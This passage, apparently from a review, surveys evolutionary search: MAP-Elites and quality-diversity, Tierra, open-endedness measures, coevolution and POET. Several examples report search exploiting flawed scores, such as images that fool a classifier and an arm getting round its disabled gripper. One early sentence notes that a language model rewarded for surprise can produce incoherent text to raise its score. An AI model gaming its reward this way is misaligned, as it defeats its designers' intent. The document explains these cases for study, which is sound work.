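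Similar conditions on novelty appear in systems from 2026. *SCOPE* (2026) evolves rules for guiding search through difficult optimization problems. Candidate rules compete on novelty only after they meet a quality requirement, since novelty alone could preserve rules that are different but consistently ineffective.

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) warns that a language model scored on how surprising its words are can raise its score by producing incoherent text. *ExTra* (2026) addresses this by giving a novelty bonus only to correct answers, with novelty measured by comparing an answer's meaning with that of earlier answers to the same question. The method uses reinforcement learning instead of evolution, but the correctness requirement works like a minimal criterion. This requirement depends on a reliable way to tell which answers are correct.

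## Can a designer ask for both quality and variety?

When a designer adds a correctness requirement or some fitness to novelty, all the candidates still compete with each other. Quality-diversity search instead holds a separate competition for each kind of candidate and looks for the best of every kind. Lehman and Stanley gave the reason in 2011. If all creatures compete on speed, even the fastest butterfly the search has produced has no chance against a bear.

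### How MAP-Elites works

Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, described MAP-Elites, now the standard quality-diversity algorithm. The designer chooses a score and a few features to vary, such as a robot's height and weight, and divides the range of each feature into intervals to make a grid. The program puts some random candidates into the cells that match their features. It then repeats three steps:

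1. Pick a filled cell at random and make a changed copy of the candidate in it.
2. Test the copy and record its score and features.
3. Put the copy in the cell that matches its features if that cell is empty or holds a lower scorer. Otherwise discard the copy.

Suppose the score is a robot's speed and the grid has four cells, one for each combination of height (short or tall) and weight (light or heavy). The search starts with one short, light robot that moves at 5 cm per second.

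| Step | Parent | Child | Child's speed | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Short, light | Short, light | 6 | Replaces its parent |
| 2 | Short, light | Tall, light | 1 | Enters an empty cell |
| 3 | Short, light | Short, light | 5.5 | Discarded |
| 4 | Tall, light | Tall, light | 9 | Replaces its parent |

The tall robot from step 2 is by far the slowest, but it survives because its cell was empty. In step 3, the search discards a robot more than five times as fast as the tall one. The two occupied cells are equally likely to supply the next parent, and in step 4 the tall robot produces a child faster than any earlier robot. A search that kept only the two fastest robots would have discarded the tall one in step 2.

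### Why separate competitions can avoid deception

The four-bit trap described earlier shows how this helps with deception. If the grid's only axis is the number of ones, it has five cells. Suppose the search starts at 0000, where steepest ascent gets stuck, and each mutation flips one bit. The search fills the cells for one, two and three ones in turn, although each new string scores lower than the last, and then reaches 1111. This takes about 26 evaluations on average. (Trying all 16 strings would be quicker, but that option disappears as strings get longer.)

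This works because the axis happens to follow the route to the goal. But with ten blocks joined, a string with three ones scores 27 whether they are all in one block or spread over several. Only the first is one mutation away from completing a block, yet a grid that counts ones puts both in the same cell.

Mouret and Clune looked for such routes in a search for small neural networks. Each network received an eight-pixel image and had to indicate whether both halves contained a target pattern. The axes were each network's connection cost and how clearly the network divided into modules. Over 20 runs, MAP-Elites produced better networks than an algorithm that selected only for accuracy.

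Most of the elites (the best candidate in each cell) had parents from nearby cells. But when the researchers traced the full ancestry of four randomly chosen elites, all four lineages had travelled long distances across the grid. Four lineages are a small sample, and a long route doesn't prove that a direct one would have failed. Mouret and Clune also cite a more direct test by Anh Nguyen and colleagues, in which searching the whole grid at once produced better candidates in each cell than searching for each cell separately.

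The encoding also affects how much these routes matter. Nadizar, Rusin and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Stepping Stones in MAP-Elites*, compared the algorithm with a genetic algorithm on a robot navigation task and found clearer evidence of stepping stones in MAP-Elites, particularly with more direct encodings.

### A proved advantage

*Quality-Diversity Algorithms Can Provably Be Helpful for Optimization* (Qian, Xue and Wang, 2024) proves that MAP-Elites can be much faster than a search guided only by the score. The score-only search keeps as many candidates as MAP-Elites has grid cells and replaces the worst one whenever a new candidate beats it. Both algorithms use the same mutations and start with the same number of random candidates.

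One of their problems is to choose a limited number of sets that together cover as many items as possible. Suppose a network has 105 points on the left and 195 on the right, with a link from every left point to every right point, and the task is to choose 105 points that touch as many links as possible. Choosing all the left points covers all 20,475 links. Choosing 105 right points covers only 11,025, or 54%, and swapping 15 or fewer of them for left points gives no improvement. To improve, the search has to swap at least 16 at once, which means flipping at least 32 bits in one mutation.

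MAP-Elites can use the number of chosen points as its axis. It then keeps the best solution it has found for each number of points, and can build a good solution by adding one point at a time. Qian and colleagues proved that, on any problem of this kind, it reaches at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the best possible coverage. The expected number of evaluations this takes is at most proportional to n²(log n + k), where n is the number of sets and k is how many the search may choose. On networks like the one above, the comparison algorithm's expected time to get much beyond half the best coverage grows exponentially with n.

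That exponential average comes from rare runs in which the whole population gets trapped. In the proof, the chance of this shrinks exponentially as n grows, but escaping takes so long that these runs still dominate the average. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a typical run of the comparison algorithm fails. The proof for MAP-Elites also follows the steps of a known greedy method, so a designer who knew enough to choose this axis could have used that method directly.

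Similar results exist for other classical problems. *Runtime Analysis of Quality Diversity Algorithms* (2023) covers finding the minimum-weight network that connects a set of points, and *Theoretical Analysis of Quality Diversity Algorithms for a Classical Path Planning Problem* (2024) covers finding the shortest paths between all pairs of points.

Experiments are mixed on whether the grid helps a designer who wants only one good result. When Mouret and Clune evolved soft robots with MAP-Elites, the best were not significantly faster than those from two ordinary evolutionary algorithms. However, Mouret and Clune had only eight finished runs of MAP-Elites and seven and five of the others, and they called all their results preliminary. Feiden and Garcke (2023) found that MAP-Elites coped well with deceptive rewards in mazes, but that a method that had no grid and wiped out candidates from time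 to time could do better.

*Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026) compares two ways of searching a pretrained model's internal space, where different points correspond to different behaviours. Quality-diversity search found a higher maximum score than a search for the single best behaviour. The researchers attribute this to quality-diversity search escaping local optima.

### A repertoire for a damaged robot

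Sometimes the designer needs the variety itself, because the best candidate may stop working. Cully and colleagues used MAP-Elites to build the archive described in the first section, which holds about 13,000 gaits for a six-legged robot and has one axis for each leg. Building it took 40 million simulations of an undamaged robot and two weeks on a 16-core computer. In a separate test with 20 million simulations, MAP-Elites still filled about 13,000 cells, while random sampling filled about 8,600.

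The damaged robot can search for a fast gait without first identifying the damage. It starts with the simulated speeds in the archive as its predictions. It tries the most promising gait, measures its real speed, and adjusts the predictions for that gait and similar ones. If a gait that relies on a broken leg turns out to be slow, the robot also lowers its predictions for other gaits that rely on that leg. It repeats this until a gait it has tried reaches at least 90% of the highest speed it still predicts.

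Cully and colleagues report that, across four kinds of damage, the gaits the robot found in about a minute were three to seven times as fast as a standard hand-designed gait on the same damaged robot.

Most of this benefit came from the archive. In simulated tests with 17 trials each, the full method reached a median speed of 0.26 metres per second. Picking gaits at random from the archive reached 0.21, while using the same learning method to adjust the robot's 36 control settings directly reached 0.04.

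The archive can help only if it contains a movement that still works after the damage. Cully and colleagues also tested a robotic arm with eight joints, which had to drop a ball into a bin despite damaged joints. It succeeded in every run for 12 of 14 kinds of damage, but in only 60% and 80% of runs for the other two. The archive lacked the movements needed in those two cases, which they blame mainly on their choice of descriptor.

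### What the axes and cells decide

Two candidates that differ only in traits the axes don't measure compete with each other, and at most one survives. The arm's axes recorded only where the gripper ended up. For each position, the search kept the posture with the most even joint angles and discarded the others, including any that would have suited an arm with a stuck joint.

Axes also let a designer ask for a feature without saying how much of it is best. In earlier work on soft robots, Cheney and colleagues wanted more designs with a stiff, bone-like material, but evolution rarely used it. Rewarding bone directly might have produced robots with too much of it. Mouret and Clune instead made the percentage of bone one axis and the percentage of filled space the other. The search found robots ranging from a fast, flexible one resembling a rabbit to a slow one resembling a turtle with a heavy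 shell. The grid also showed a narrow column of unusually fast robots. These were all one cube wide and benefited from a quirk of the simulator.

Smaller cells preserve finer differences but leave fewer evaluations for each cell. The archive for the six-legged robot used an average of 2,560 simulations per cell. With ten levels on each axis instead of five, it would have had a million cells and only 40 simulations for each. In the soft-robot experiment, the ordinary algorithms concentrated on far fewer cells than MAP-Elites, and their elites typically came closer to the best known scores for their cells. Mouret and Clune suggest starting with large cells and dividing them later. *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation* (Vassiliades and Mouret, 2018) proposes saving evaluations by using what elites from different cells have in common.

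The cell boundaries also affect which candidates breed. Because MAP-Elites picks filled cells at random, a region divided into ten cells can supply ten times as many parents as a region with only one. A designer who divides light robots into ten weight classes and puts all the heavy ones in one class therefore directs most of the search towards light robots, even though weight isn't part of the score.

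Even the rule for entering cells can change how varied a search appears. In *Quality-Diversity Search in Sound Generation* (2026), each cell stood for a class of sound, and the score was a classifier's confidence that a sound belonged to that class. When one sound could enter any number of cells, the grid was full from the start. When each sound could enter only the class the classifier was most confident in, the runs filled about 57% of the cells. Full coverage under the first rule is therefore weak evidence of variety. A related measure adds up the scores of all the elites, but Feiden and Garcke found that it poorly predicted whether a search would solve a maze.

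Mouret and Clune acknowledge that MAP-Elites cannot be open-ended, because it never adds new kinds of cell to the original grid. In nature, by contrast, beavers build dams that create new places for other species to live.

### Descriptors learned from data

Designers still normally choose the axes by hand. *Discrete Gene Crossover Accelerates Solution Discovery in Quality-Diversity Algorithms* (2026) describes the axes as defined by expert users. *Vector Quantized-Elites* (2025) calls dividing up the behaviour space the main challenge of MAP-Elites, because the right division depends heavily on the problem.

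*Unsupervised Behaviour Discovery with Quality-Diversity Optimisation* (2021) presents AURORA, which learns the descriptors instead. AURORA records sensor data while each candidate acts, and an encoder compresses the data into a few numbers that serve as the descriptor. *Relevance-guided Unsupervised Discovery of Abilities with Quality-Diversity Algorithms* (2022) explains that AURORA alternates between searching with the current encoder and retraining it on the behaviours found so far. After each retraining, AURORA recalculates the descriptor of every stored candidate, so two gaits that counted as alike early in the search may count as different later.

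Learned descriptors can work almost as well as hand-chosen ones. *Neuroevolution is a Competitive Alternative to Reinforcement Learning for Skill Discovery* (2022) reports that AURORA performed only very slightly worse than MAP-Elites. A version that also used gradients, which show how to change a controller to improve its score, adapted better when the researchers changed the gravity in a robot simulation.

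But the designer still chooses which sensor data the encoder receives. Which gaits count as new would depend on whether the data came from every joint or only from the feet. A common kind of encoder also learns to keep whatever helps it reconstruct the data, which may not be what the designer cares about. If the data came from a camera, a change in the lighting might count as a new behaviour.

### A flawed score in every cell

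Neither kind of descriptor corrects a flawed score, because candidates still compete on that score within each cell. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) used MAP-Elites to evolve images for an image-recognition network. Each cell stood for one class of object, and the score was the network's confidence that the image belonged to that class. So the same network supplied the cells and the score. *Exploring Definitions of Quality and Diversity in Sonic Measurement Spaces* (2025) describes this arrangement as typical of early systems for automated creative search.

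With a network trained on handwritten digits, the search filled all ten cells with images that looked nothing like digits. After 200 generations, the network's median confidence in them was 99.99%. With another network, which recognised 1,000 classes of object, the median confidence was only 21.59% after 20,000 generations when the genotype listed every pixel separately, but it reached 88.11% after 5,000 generations with an encoding that favoured regular patterns.

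Many of these images contained something typical of their class without showing the object. The "starfish", for example, had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water. Images for different classes often looked very different from one another, so their variety did not expose the problem. The grid did not cause it, because Nguyen and colleagues got the same results when they evolved images for one class at a time. They then retrained the digit network to recognise the misleading images as a separate class, but even after many rounds, evolution kept finding new images that fooled it.

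A search that rewards variety can also find ways around the designer's restrictions. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment in which MAP-Elites searched for ways a robot arm could move a small box to as many places on a table as possible. The researchers then disabled the gripper so it could not open or close, expecting the arm to push the box around clumsily. Instead, the search found ways to hit the box so that the box forced the gripper open and became wedged inside, which let the arm carry it to a wide range of positions.

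One way to check an archive is to test it on something that the search never used. *DEI* (2026) uses MAP-Elites to evolve programs for Core War, a game in which programs try to disable each other in a shared memory. The archive's two axes are the share of memory that a program touches and its code length multiplied by its average lifespan. The score that decides which program keeps a cell changes during the search, so the researchers test the final programs against a fixed group of human-written opponents from outside the search.

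## What steers evolution when survival is the only requirement?

The Core War archive kept programs according to a score and two axes that the researchers chose. Tierra, Thomas Ray's world of self-copying programs, has neither. A line of programs continues only if its members copy themselves before the system deletes them. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, Ray (1991) objected that organisms in most simulations cannot "invent their own fitness functions". He hoped Tierra would produce a burst of diversity like the Cambrian explosion, when most major groups of animals appeared.

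### Copying, deletion and parasites in Tierra

Tierra's memory holds 60,000 instructions. Ray started each run with a single hand-written program of 80 instructions, called the ancestor. The ancestor finds its beginning and end, calculates its length, reserves a block of memory that long, and copies itself into the block one instruction at a time. The copy then gets its own simulated processor and copies itself in the same way.

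After about 375 copies, the memory is 80% full and a routine called the reaper starts deleting programs. New programs join the bottom of a queue, and the reaper deletes the one at the top. Errors move a program up the queue, and success at certain difficult instructions moves it down. Old age and faulty code therefore both raise the risk of deletion.

Programs in Tierra find pieces of code by searching nearby memory for short marker patterns. They cannot write in another program's block, but they can read and run the code there. These rules made parasites possible. In the ancestor, 1100 marks the start of the copying routine and 1110 marks the end of the program. A single mutation can change the first marker into 1110. The mutant then measures itself only as far as that marker and produces a 45-instruction copy without the copying routine. This short program cannot reproduce alone, but it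 can run a neighbour's copying routine.

Parasites usually appeared within the first few million instructions of a run. When they became too common, many could no longer find a host nearby. Their failed searches counted as errors, so the reaper deleted these parasites, and the hosts recovered.

Other programs then evolved defences. Some 79-instruction programs resisted the 45-instruction parasite, until a 51-instruction parasite overcame that resistance. Ray also found hyper-parasites, which take over a parasite's processor when the parasite runs their copying routine. The routine replaces the location and length stored in the processor with those of the hyper-parasite, so the processor makes copies of the hyper-parasite from then on.

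Hyper-parasites drove the parasites extinct, which left populations of closely related programs. Then 61-instruction programs evolved that could copy themselves only next to others of their kind, because they passed control of their processors to their neighbors. Eventually, 27-instruction cheaters settled in the gaps between these programs and captured the processors as control passed across.

Ray programmed none of these relationships, and they affected which other programs survived. In one test, he turned off mutation and started with host programs of 20 different lengths. After 30 million instructions, only the eight shortest remained. When he added one kind of parasite to the same starting mix, 16 lengths remained after 35 million instructions, including the parasite's. He describes only one run of each, so chance may have affected the size of the difference.

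### What Ray still decided

Ray wrote the ancestor and the reaper's rules, set the mutation rates, and decided how much processor time each program received. He also designed the instruction set with only 32 instructions and no numerical addresses, so that mutations would not break almost every program.

The rule for sharing processor time largely determined how long the programs became. The ancestor needs about 800 steps to copy itself, and an equally efficient program half as long needs about 400. If every turn on the processor lasts 20 steps, the ancestor needs 40 turns and the shorter program needs 20. But if each turn lasts as many steps as the program has instructions, both need ten. Ray could also make turns grow faster than program length, which favours long programs.

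The table's results for equal turns come from *Complex Structures* (Ray, 1995), where the ancestor had 82 instructions. The other results come from the 1991 paper.

| Length of each turn | What evolved |
|---|---|
| Equal for all programs | Programs shrank to between 23 and 43 instructions, then stopped changing significantly |
| Proportional to program length | Lengths stayed in the 80s for at least 178 million instructions, then jumped to between 400 and 800 |
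| Growing faster than program length | Programs usually grew to several hundred instructions and levelled off, but passed 23,000 in one run |

A program with 43 instructions was more efficient for its size than the shortest programs, which had 23. It used 3.3 processor steps for each instruction it copied, compared with about 5 for the shorter programs. It copied three instructions before checking whether it had finished, while the shorter programs checked after every one. Selection for speed therefore produced shorter code and, in some runs, more intricate code.

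The mutation rate affected how quickly programs became efficient, how varied they were, and whether the population survived. *Evolutionary Optimization* (Ray, 1995) compares mutation rates ranging from one in 128 individuals per generation to every individual. Programs became efficient fastest without endangering the population when one in four individuals mutated. The greatest variety of coexisting programs appeared at one in eight or one in 16. Populations often died out when half or all of the individuals mutated.

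A designer who builds a world like this should not expect its inhabitants to be useful. Ray cites the theorist Peter Cariani, who warned that systems that evolve their own standards of success may diverge from what people want. The 27-instruction cheaters, for example, are good only at surviving among a particular kind of neighbour.

### Does complexity rise because selection favours it?

Tierra's programs often became shorter while the relationships between them became more elaborate, so whether complexity rose depends on what one measures. Biologists have a related dispute about life on Earth. The most complex organisms today are far more complex than any alive three billion years ago, but this does not show that selection generally favours complexity.

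The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued in *Full House* (1996) that the rise in complexity could be a passive by-product of variation. Life began close to the minimum possible complexity, so variation had much more room to increase complexity than to reduce it. Bacteria remained abundant throughout, while a few lineages became far more complex.

A simple model shows how complexity can rise even when nothing favours it. In the model, 1,000 lineages start at complexity 1. At each step, each lineage moves up or down by one with equal probability, but none can fall below 1. After 100 steps, the average complexity is between 8 and 9, and the most complex lineage is typically at about 34. After 400 steps, the average is between 16 and 17 and the maximum is about 68, though the most common level is still 1.

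The biologist Daniel McShea proposed ways to tell a passive trend in complexity from one that selection or some other bias drives. One is to check whether the minimum complexity rises along with the maximum. Another is to compare ancestors with their descendants. In a passive trend, lineages far from the minimum should become simpler about as often as they become more complex.

If the passive view is right, a designer who wants complexity should start with something simple, ensure that extra complexity does little harm to survival, keep many lineages alive and wait. This would be slow, since doubling the maximum complexity in the model takes four times as long, and would produce a few complex candidates among many simple ones. If selection drives the trend, the designer should find out what makes complexity useful and build that into the world. That could work faster, but complexity may stop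 rising once it no longer brings an advantage.

In *The MODES Toolbox*, Dolson, Vostinar and colleagues (2019) ran Avida with and without rewards for logic functions, 30 times at each of three population sizes. Program complexity was still rising at the end of the runs with rewards, but without them it rose quickly, then fell and levelled off.

Time and mutation were not enough to increase complexity in these Avida experiments, but the experiments were not a fair test of Gould's explanation. A passive trend needs lineages that can become more complex with little disadvantage and survive alongside simpler ones. In Avida, longer programs take more time to copy, and these environments supported only one way of life.

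### Three tests of open-endedness

Researchers disagree about what an open-ended system should keep producing. *On Creativity and Open-Endedness* (Soros, Adams and colleagues, 2024) lists definitions based on new forms, new adaptations and rising complexity, and finds no consensus on a standard measure.

Mark Bedau and Norman Packard devised the best-known test, evolutionary activity statistics. The researcher first decides what counts as a component, such as a gene, a genotype or a family of species. Each component has a counter that goes up by one for every time step in which the component exists. Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998), in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, use three statistics:

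- Diversity is the number of components present.
- Mean activity is the total of their counters divided by the diversity.
- New activity measures the contribution of components that have recently lasted long enough to suggest that they are useful.

To judge whether a genotype has lasted longer than chance would explain, the researchers run a "neutral shadow", a second population with the same timing of births and deaths but random selection. If genotypes in the shadow rarely last 100 steps, one that lasts 1,000 in the real population probably has some advantage. A system counts as unbounded if new activity stays positive and total activity keeps growing.

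MODES, the toolbox by Dolson and colleagues, treats open-endedness as a matter of degree. It excludes components whose descendants soon die out and takes four measurements of the rest. Change is the number of components that were absent from the previous sample, and novelty is the number that have never appeared before. Complexity is the largest number of useful instructions in any one program, where an instruction is useful if disabling it lowers fitness. Ecology measures variety with Shannon entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is each component's share of the population. For example, four equally common components give 2 bits.

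In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024), Edward Hughes and colleagues proposed calling a system open-ended if its output is both novel and learnable to an observer. The observer watches what the system produces and tries to predict what comes next. The output is novel if an observer who stops learning at any point would find later products harder and harder to predict. It is learnable if seeing more of the history improves the observer's predictions.

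These tests can disagree about the same system. For example, a world might contain ten equally common kinds of program. Six never change because every mutation is fatal to them. The other four are hosts and parasites competing over recognition codes, each a random string of 40 bits. Every 1,000 steps, a new code replaces each old one. In the neutral shadow, no kind lasts more than 100 steps.

Mean activity is about 60,000 after 100,000 steps and about 120,000 after 200,000. Almost all of this comes from the six kinds that never change, but the new codes keep new activity positive, so the world passes the activity test.

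With a MODES sample every 1,000 steps, change and novelty are both 4 each time. Complexity stays the same because every code has the same length, and ecology, the measure of variety, stays at 3.3 bits.

The output fails Hughes and colleagues' test for novelty because later codes are no harder to predict than earlier ones. An observer soon learns the six fixed programs and the format of the codes, but can never predict the next code. MODES still counts four new components in every sample.

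### Has any artificial system passed?

The fossil record passed the activity test when Bedau and colleagues counted families of species as components, because the number of families kept growing. They caution that recent fossils are easier to find than old ones, which can exaggerate the growth. They also tested Echo, John Holland's model of agents that fight, trade and mate, and found that its diversity stayed bounded at every setting they tried. *An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics* reports that Tierra did not reach the unbounded class either.

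According to Channon's *Passing the ALife test*, Geb was the first autonomous artificial system to pass that test. Geb is a virtual world of up to 400 organisms whose evolved neural networks control actions such as turning, killing and reproducing. In a typical run with more than 580 million births, new activity was positive and mean activity kept rising well above the shadow's. Seventeen of the 20 runs showed this pattern.

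Channon then looked for weaknesses in the test. When diversity is bounded, a single component that never dies out is enough to make mean activity rise forever, so he recommended the median. Geb's median activity also rose, but after adjustment for the shadow it appeared bounded. He didn't trust this result either, because the shadow drifts away from the population it is supposed to match. He proposed resetting the shadow regularly and called the results inconclusive. A fuller account, *Unbounded Evolutionary Dynamics in a System of Agents that Actively Process and Transform Their Environment*, again classifies Geb as unbounded.

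Replacing the mean with the median only partly solves the problem. Dolson and colleagues point out that the median also rises forever if just over half the components never change, as in the imaginary world above, where six of the ten never change.

Most other evidence points to levelling off. *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution* says that Tierra and Avida produced many kinds of organism at first but eventually petered out. *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist* (2025) still describes plateaus in complexity as the usual outcome, though it cites a 2019 work for this. Dolson and colleagues' results for Avida are less clear, because novelty declined slowly in both environments but complexity was still rising in the one with rewards.

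A finite run can't prove that a system has stopped for good. A quantity that grows with the logarithm of time gains as much between generations 10,000 and 100,000 as between 1,000 and 10,000. It has no limit, but it looks almost flat on a graph with linear axes. Dolson and colleagues therefore recommend fitting curves to the data and checking whether the best-fitting one has a limit.

That method can contradict the formal definition that Bedau and colleagues use, under which a quantity is unbounded only if it grows at least in proportion to time. Suppose diversity grows with the square root of time, from 1,000 kinds after a million steps to 10,000 after 100 million. Diversity would grow without limit but still count as bounded under their definition.

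Measurements can also help designers find out what keeps a system producing change and novelty. Dolson and colleagues describe experiments by Lisa Soros in Chromaria, a world of coloured agents that can reproduce only after finding a place that matches their colours. Agents that settle change the colours that later agents encounter. Soros found strong evidence that change and novelty in Chromaria depended on three conditions: the requirement for reproduction, new ways of meeting it as new kinds of agent evolve, and the agents' control over how they interact with the world. POET also lets evolution supply new challenges, by evolving obstacle courses together with the agents that cross them.

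### How the choice of measure favours some worlds over others

A designer who gives no organism a score may still use one of these measures to choose between worlds. If the designer tries 50 sets of rules and keeps the one that produces the most novelty, novelty has become the objective of a search over rules.

The measure depends on what its designer chooses to count, because researchers can gather statistics only for kinds of entity that they specify in advance (*An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution*, 2019). If they count genotypes, a group of programs that starts to reproduce as a single unit may not stand out in the statistics. Bedau and colleagues accept this weakness but expect major innovations to show up indirectly in statistics at other levels. They also acknowledge that a system's class may depend on whether researchers count genes or physical traits.

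Channon had to make such a choice for Geb. He first counted whole rules for building neural networks, but many mutations changed a rule without changing the network. Each of these mutations restarted the activity count, so he switched to counting only the parts of a rule where mutations usually changed the network. This was reasonable, but it required detailed knowledge of Geb and is hard to carry over to another system. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) similarly objects that some of the measurements in MODES make sense only in Avida.

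The MODES measure of complexity can also give fragile programs higher scores than robust ones, even when the designer wants robustness. If a program has two working copies of a function, disabling an instruction in either copy does no harm, so neither copy adds to the program's complexity score. A program with only one copy scores higher, although it has less protection against mutation.

Hughes and colleagues' definition leaves the choice of observer open. An observer with little memory may find a sequence unpredictable even though one with more memory can detect its pattern. People, image-recognition networks and language models may detect different features of the same world. The choice of observer therefore partly determines which products count as new.

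The measure a designer chooses can affect which settings they keep, even in a simple system. Dolson and colleagues evolved strings of 20 bits on artificial fitness landscapes. Doubling the mutation rate raised novelty at the end of the runs by 0.3 standard deviations but lowered complexity by 2.6. A designer would therefore keep the higher rate when judging by novelty but not by complexity.

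## What happens when the problems evolve along with the solutions?

In Tierra, hosts and parasites evolved in response to each other. This is coevolution, in which a candidate's success depends on other evolving candidates or problems. A designer can also set it up on purpose, using a fixed scoring rule under which a candidate's score depends on its current opponents. An unchanged chess program might win 90% of its games against one generation of opponents and 40% against those a hundred generations later.

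### Hillis's sorting networks and parasites

Hillis (1990) was the first to successfully use coevolution to solve an engineering problem, in *Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*. The problem was to design a sorting network, a fixed sequence of steps that puts numbers in order. Each step compares the numbers in two set positions and swaps them if they are out of order. The best known network for 16 numbers had 65 steps in 1962, and human designers had reduced this to 60 by 1969.

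Hillis evolved 65,536 sorting networks on a grid for up to 5,000 generations and scored each by the share of randomly sampled test cases it sorted correctly. The best network had 65 steps. Populations got stuck at local optima, and most tests soon became too easy to distinguish good networks from slightly worse ones. For example, a network that fails on 1% of inputs passes 15 random tests 86% of the time.

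Hillis then added a second population, the parasites. Each parasite was a set of 10 to 20 test cases, and it scored one point for each test that the network at the same place on the grid failed. When a flawed network became common, the tests that exposed its flaw spread too. The best network from these runs had 61 steps, one more than the best known.

The experiment leaves some doubt about how much of the gain came from coevolution. Hillis does not say how many runs each method had. Small test sets also meant that each generation took less computation, so the runs with parasites could go on longer. He also tried varying the tests without evolving them but gives no results, so tests that merely changed might have helped almost as much. Hillis also started every network with 32 steps that most of the best known designs share. If those steps survived, evolution supplied only 29 of the 61 steps.

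### Cycling

Coevolution can keep both populations changing without improving either. In *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots*, Cartlidge and Bullock (2004) demonstrate this with rock-paper-scissors. Suppose population B plays paper half the time and rock and scissors a quarter each. If a draw counts as half a win, scissors scores 62.5% against B, paper 50% and rock 37.5%. Selection in population A therefore favours scissors, which makes rock the best move for B, and so on. The table follows two populations that each play a favourite move half the time.

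| | A's favourite | B's favourite | A's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Scissors | Paper | 53% |
| B switches | Scissors | Rock | 47% |
| A switches | Paper | Rock | 53% |
| B switches | Paper | Scissors | 47% |
| A switches | Rock | Scissors | 53% |
| B switches | Rock | Paper | 47% |
| A switches | Scissors | Paper | 53% |

After six switches, both populations are back where they started, even though each switch improved results against the current opponent. The safest strategy is to play each move a third of the time, which no opponent can exploit. But a player who does this scores 50% against everyone, so while B favours paper, players in A who favour scissors score higher and are selected instead.

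In Cartlidge and Bullock's experiment, each population had 20 players, and each genotype encoded the player's probability of choosing each of the three moves. A typical run lasted 256 generations and completed a full cycle about every 40 generations.

You can't tell cycling from progress by graphing scores over time, because the opponents change too. Watson and Pollack (2001), in *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate*, separate a player's perceived performance from its performance on an external measure. A partial substitute for an external measure is to match the best player of each generation against the best opponents of all earlier generations. If both sides are improving, recent players should beat old opponents, by wider margins the older those opponents are. But when Cartlidge and Bullock looked at 22 published plots of such matches, only eight showed progress. Ten had an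 irregular tartan pattern, which can result from either irregular cycling or random drift.

A common remedy is to make candidates compete against past opponents as well as current ones. The Hall of Fame, which Christopher Rosin introduced in 1997, does this by keeping the best individual from every generation. In the example above, B could not gain by returning to paper if it also had to play the scissors players it met earlier. But Cartlidge (2004) argues in *Rules of Engagement* that as the Hall of Fame grows, a larger share of the opponents no longer evolve, so the score becomes nearly fixed and the problem of local optima returns.

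### Mediocre stability and disengagement

Two populations can also settle into scoring reasonably well without becoming good at the task. Cartlidge calls this mediocre stability and gives the example of two populations of chess players that take turns playing white. If every player deliberately loses when playing black, everyone wins half their games, just as they would if they were all equally strong. The designer wanted good chess, but the players can satisfy the explicit incentive without it. Cartlidge knew of no method designed specifically to prevent this.

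The third failure, disengagement, occurs when one side gets so far ahead that selection can no longer favor the better opponents on the other side. Suppose most parasites defeat every host, but a few lose to the best hosts. Only those few show which hosts are better, but they also have the lowest scores among the parasites, so they leave the fewest offspring. Once they disappear, every host gets the same low score and every parasite the same high one. Both populations then drift, and harmful mutations can accumulate.

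Designers can prevent this by not rewarding a problem for being as hard as possible. In one example, researchers evolved programs to decide whether a string of bits contains more 1s or more 0s, which is hardest when the numbers are nearly equal. A string scored zero if the program classified it correctly. Otherwise, its score was the distance between its share of 1s and one half. A misclassified string with 70% 1s therefore scored 0.2, while one with 51% scored 0.01. Selection favoured the easiest strings that the program still got wrong. This worked only because the researchers already knew what makes a string difficult.

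Researchers are still studying these failures. *Governing Strategic Dynamics* (2025) reviews three well-documented pathologies of coevolving populations, including cycles like the one in rock-paper-scissors.

### One success is enough

In *Minimal Criterion Coevolution*, Brant and Stanley (2017) removed the contest. They evolved mazes alongside neural networks for solving them. A network could reproduce if it solved at least one maze, and a maze could reproduce if at least one network solved it. Solving more mazes, or being solved by more networks, gave no further reproductive advantage.

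An impossible maze leaves no offspring under this rule, so selection does not favour mazes that are too hard for the networks to solve. A single run produced a broad range of mazes and routes through them without a behaviour descriptor or an archive, and the mazes became more complex.

In *How The Strictness Of The Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution*, Soros, Cheney and Stanley (2016) found that evolution stagnated completely when the minimal criterion was either extremely strict or fully relaxed. It produced orderly divergence between these extremes.

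*Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) points out two limits of Brant and Stanley's method. A network that has solved a maze is under no pressure to solve it better. The search also rejects any maze that no current network can solve, even if one could learn to with a little practice. Complexity can therefore increase only through drift, much as in Gould's passive account of complexity in nature.

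### How POET works

POET evolves obstacle courses together with simulated two-legged robots that walk through them. Each course has its own agent, a neural network that controls the robot's hips and knees. The agent earns points for moving forward, loses some for tilting its body or using its motors, and loses 100 for falling. It solves a course by reaching the end with at least 230 points.

The search starts with flat ground and an untrained agent, and then repeats these steps, though it trains agents more often than it makes new courses or tries transfers:

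1. Make changed copies of courses whose agents score at least 200. A mutation might make the gaps wider, the stumps taller or the ground rougher.
2. Discard a new course if its starting agent scores below 50 or above 300 on it. These bounds remove courses that look too hard or too easy. Courses unlike earlier ones have priority.
3. Train each agent on its own course. POET tries 512 random variations of the agent's network and shifts the network towards those that score better.
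4. Try copies of the other agents on each course, both as they are and after one step of training. If one beats the course's own agent, it takes over.

When the list of active courses is full, the oldest one leaves to make room for a new one.

The lower bound of 50 lets POET keep courses that no agent has solved yet. If the designers raised it to 230, POET would accept only courses that the starting agent could already solve and would lose much of its advantage over Brant and Stanley's method.

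Transfers can help an agent escape a local optimum. In one run, the agent on flat ground had learned to shuffle along without standing up. POET copied it to a new course with small stumps, where the copy eventually learned to stand and jump. POET then transferred the copy back to the flat course, where further training brought its score to 349. The original shuffling agent reached only 309 with the same amount of training and no transfer.

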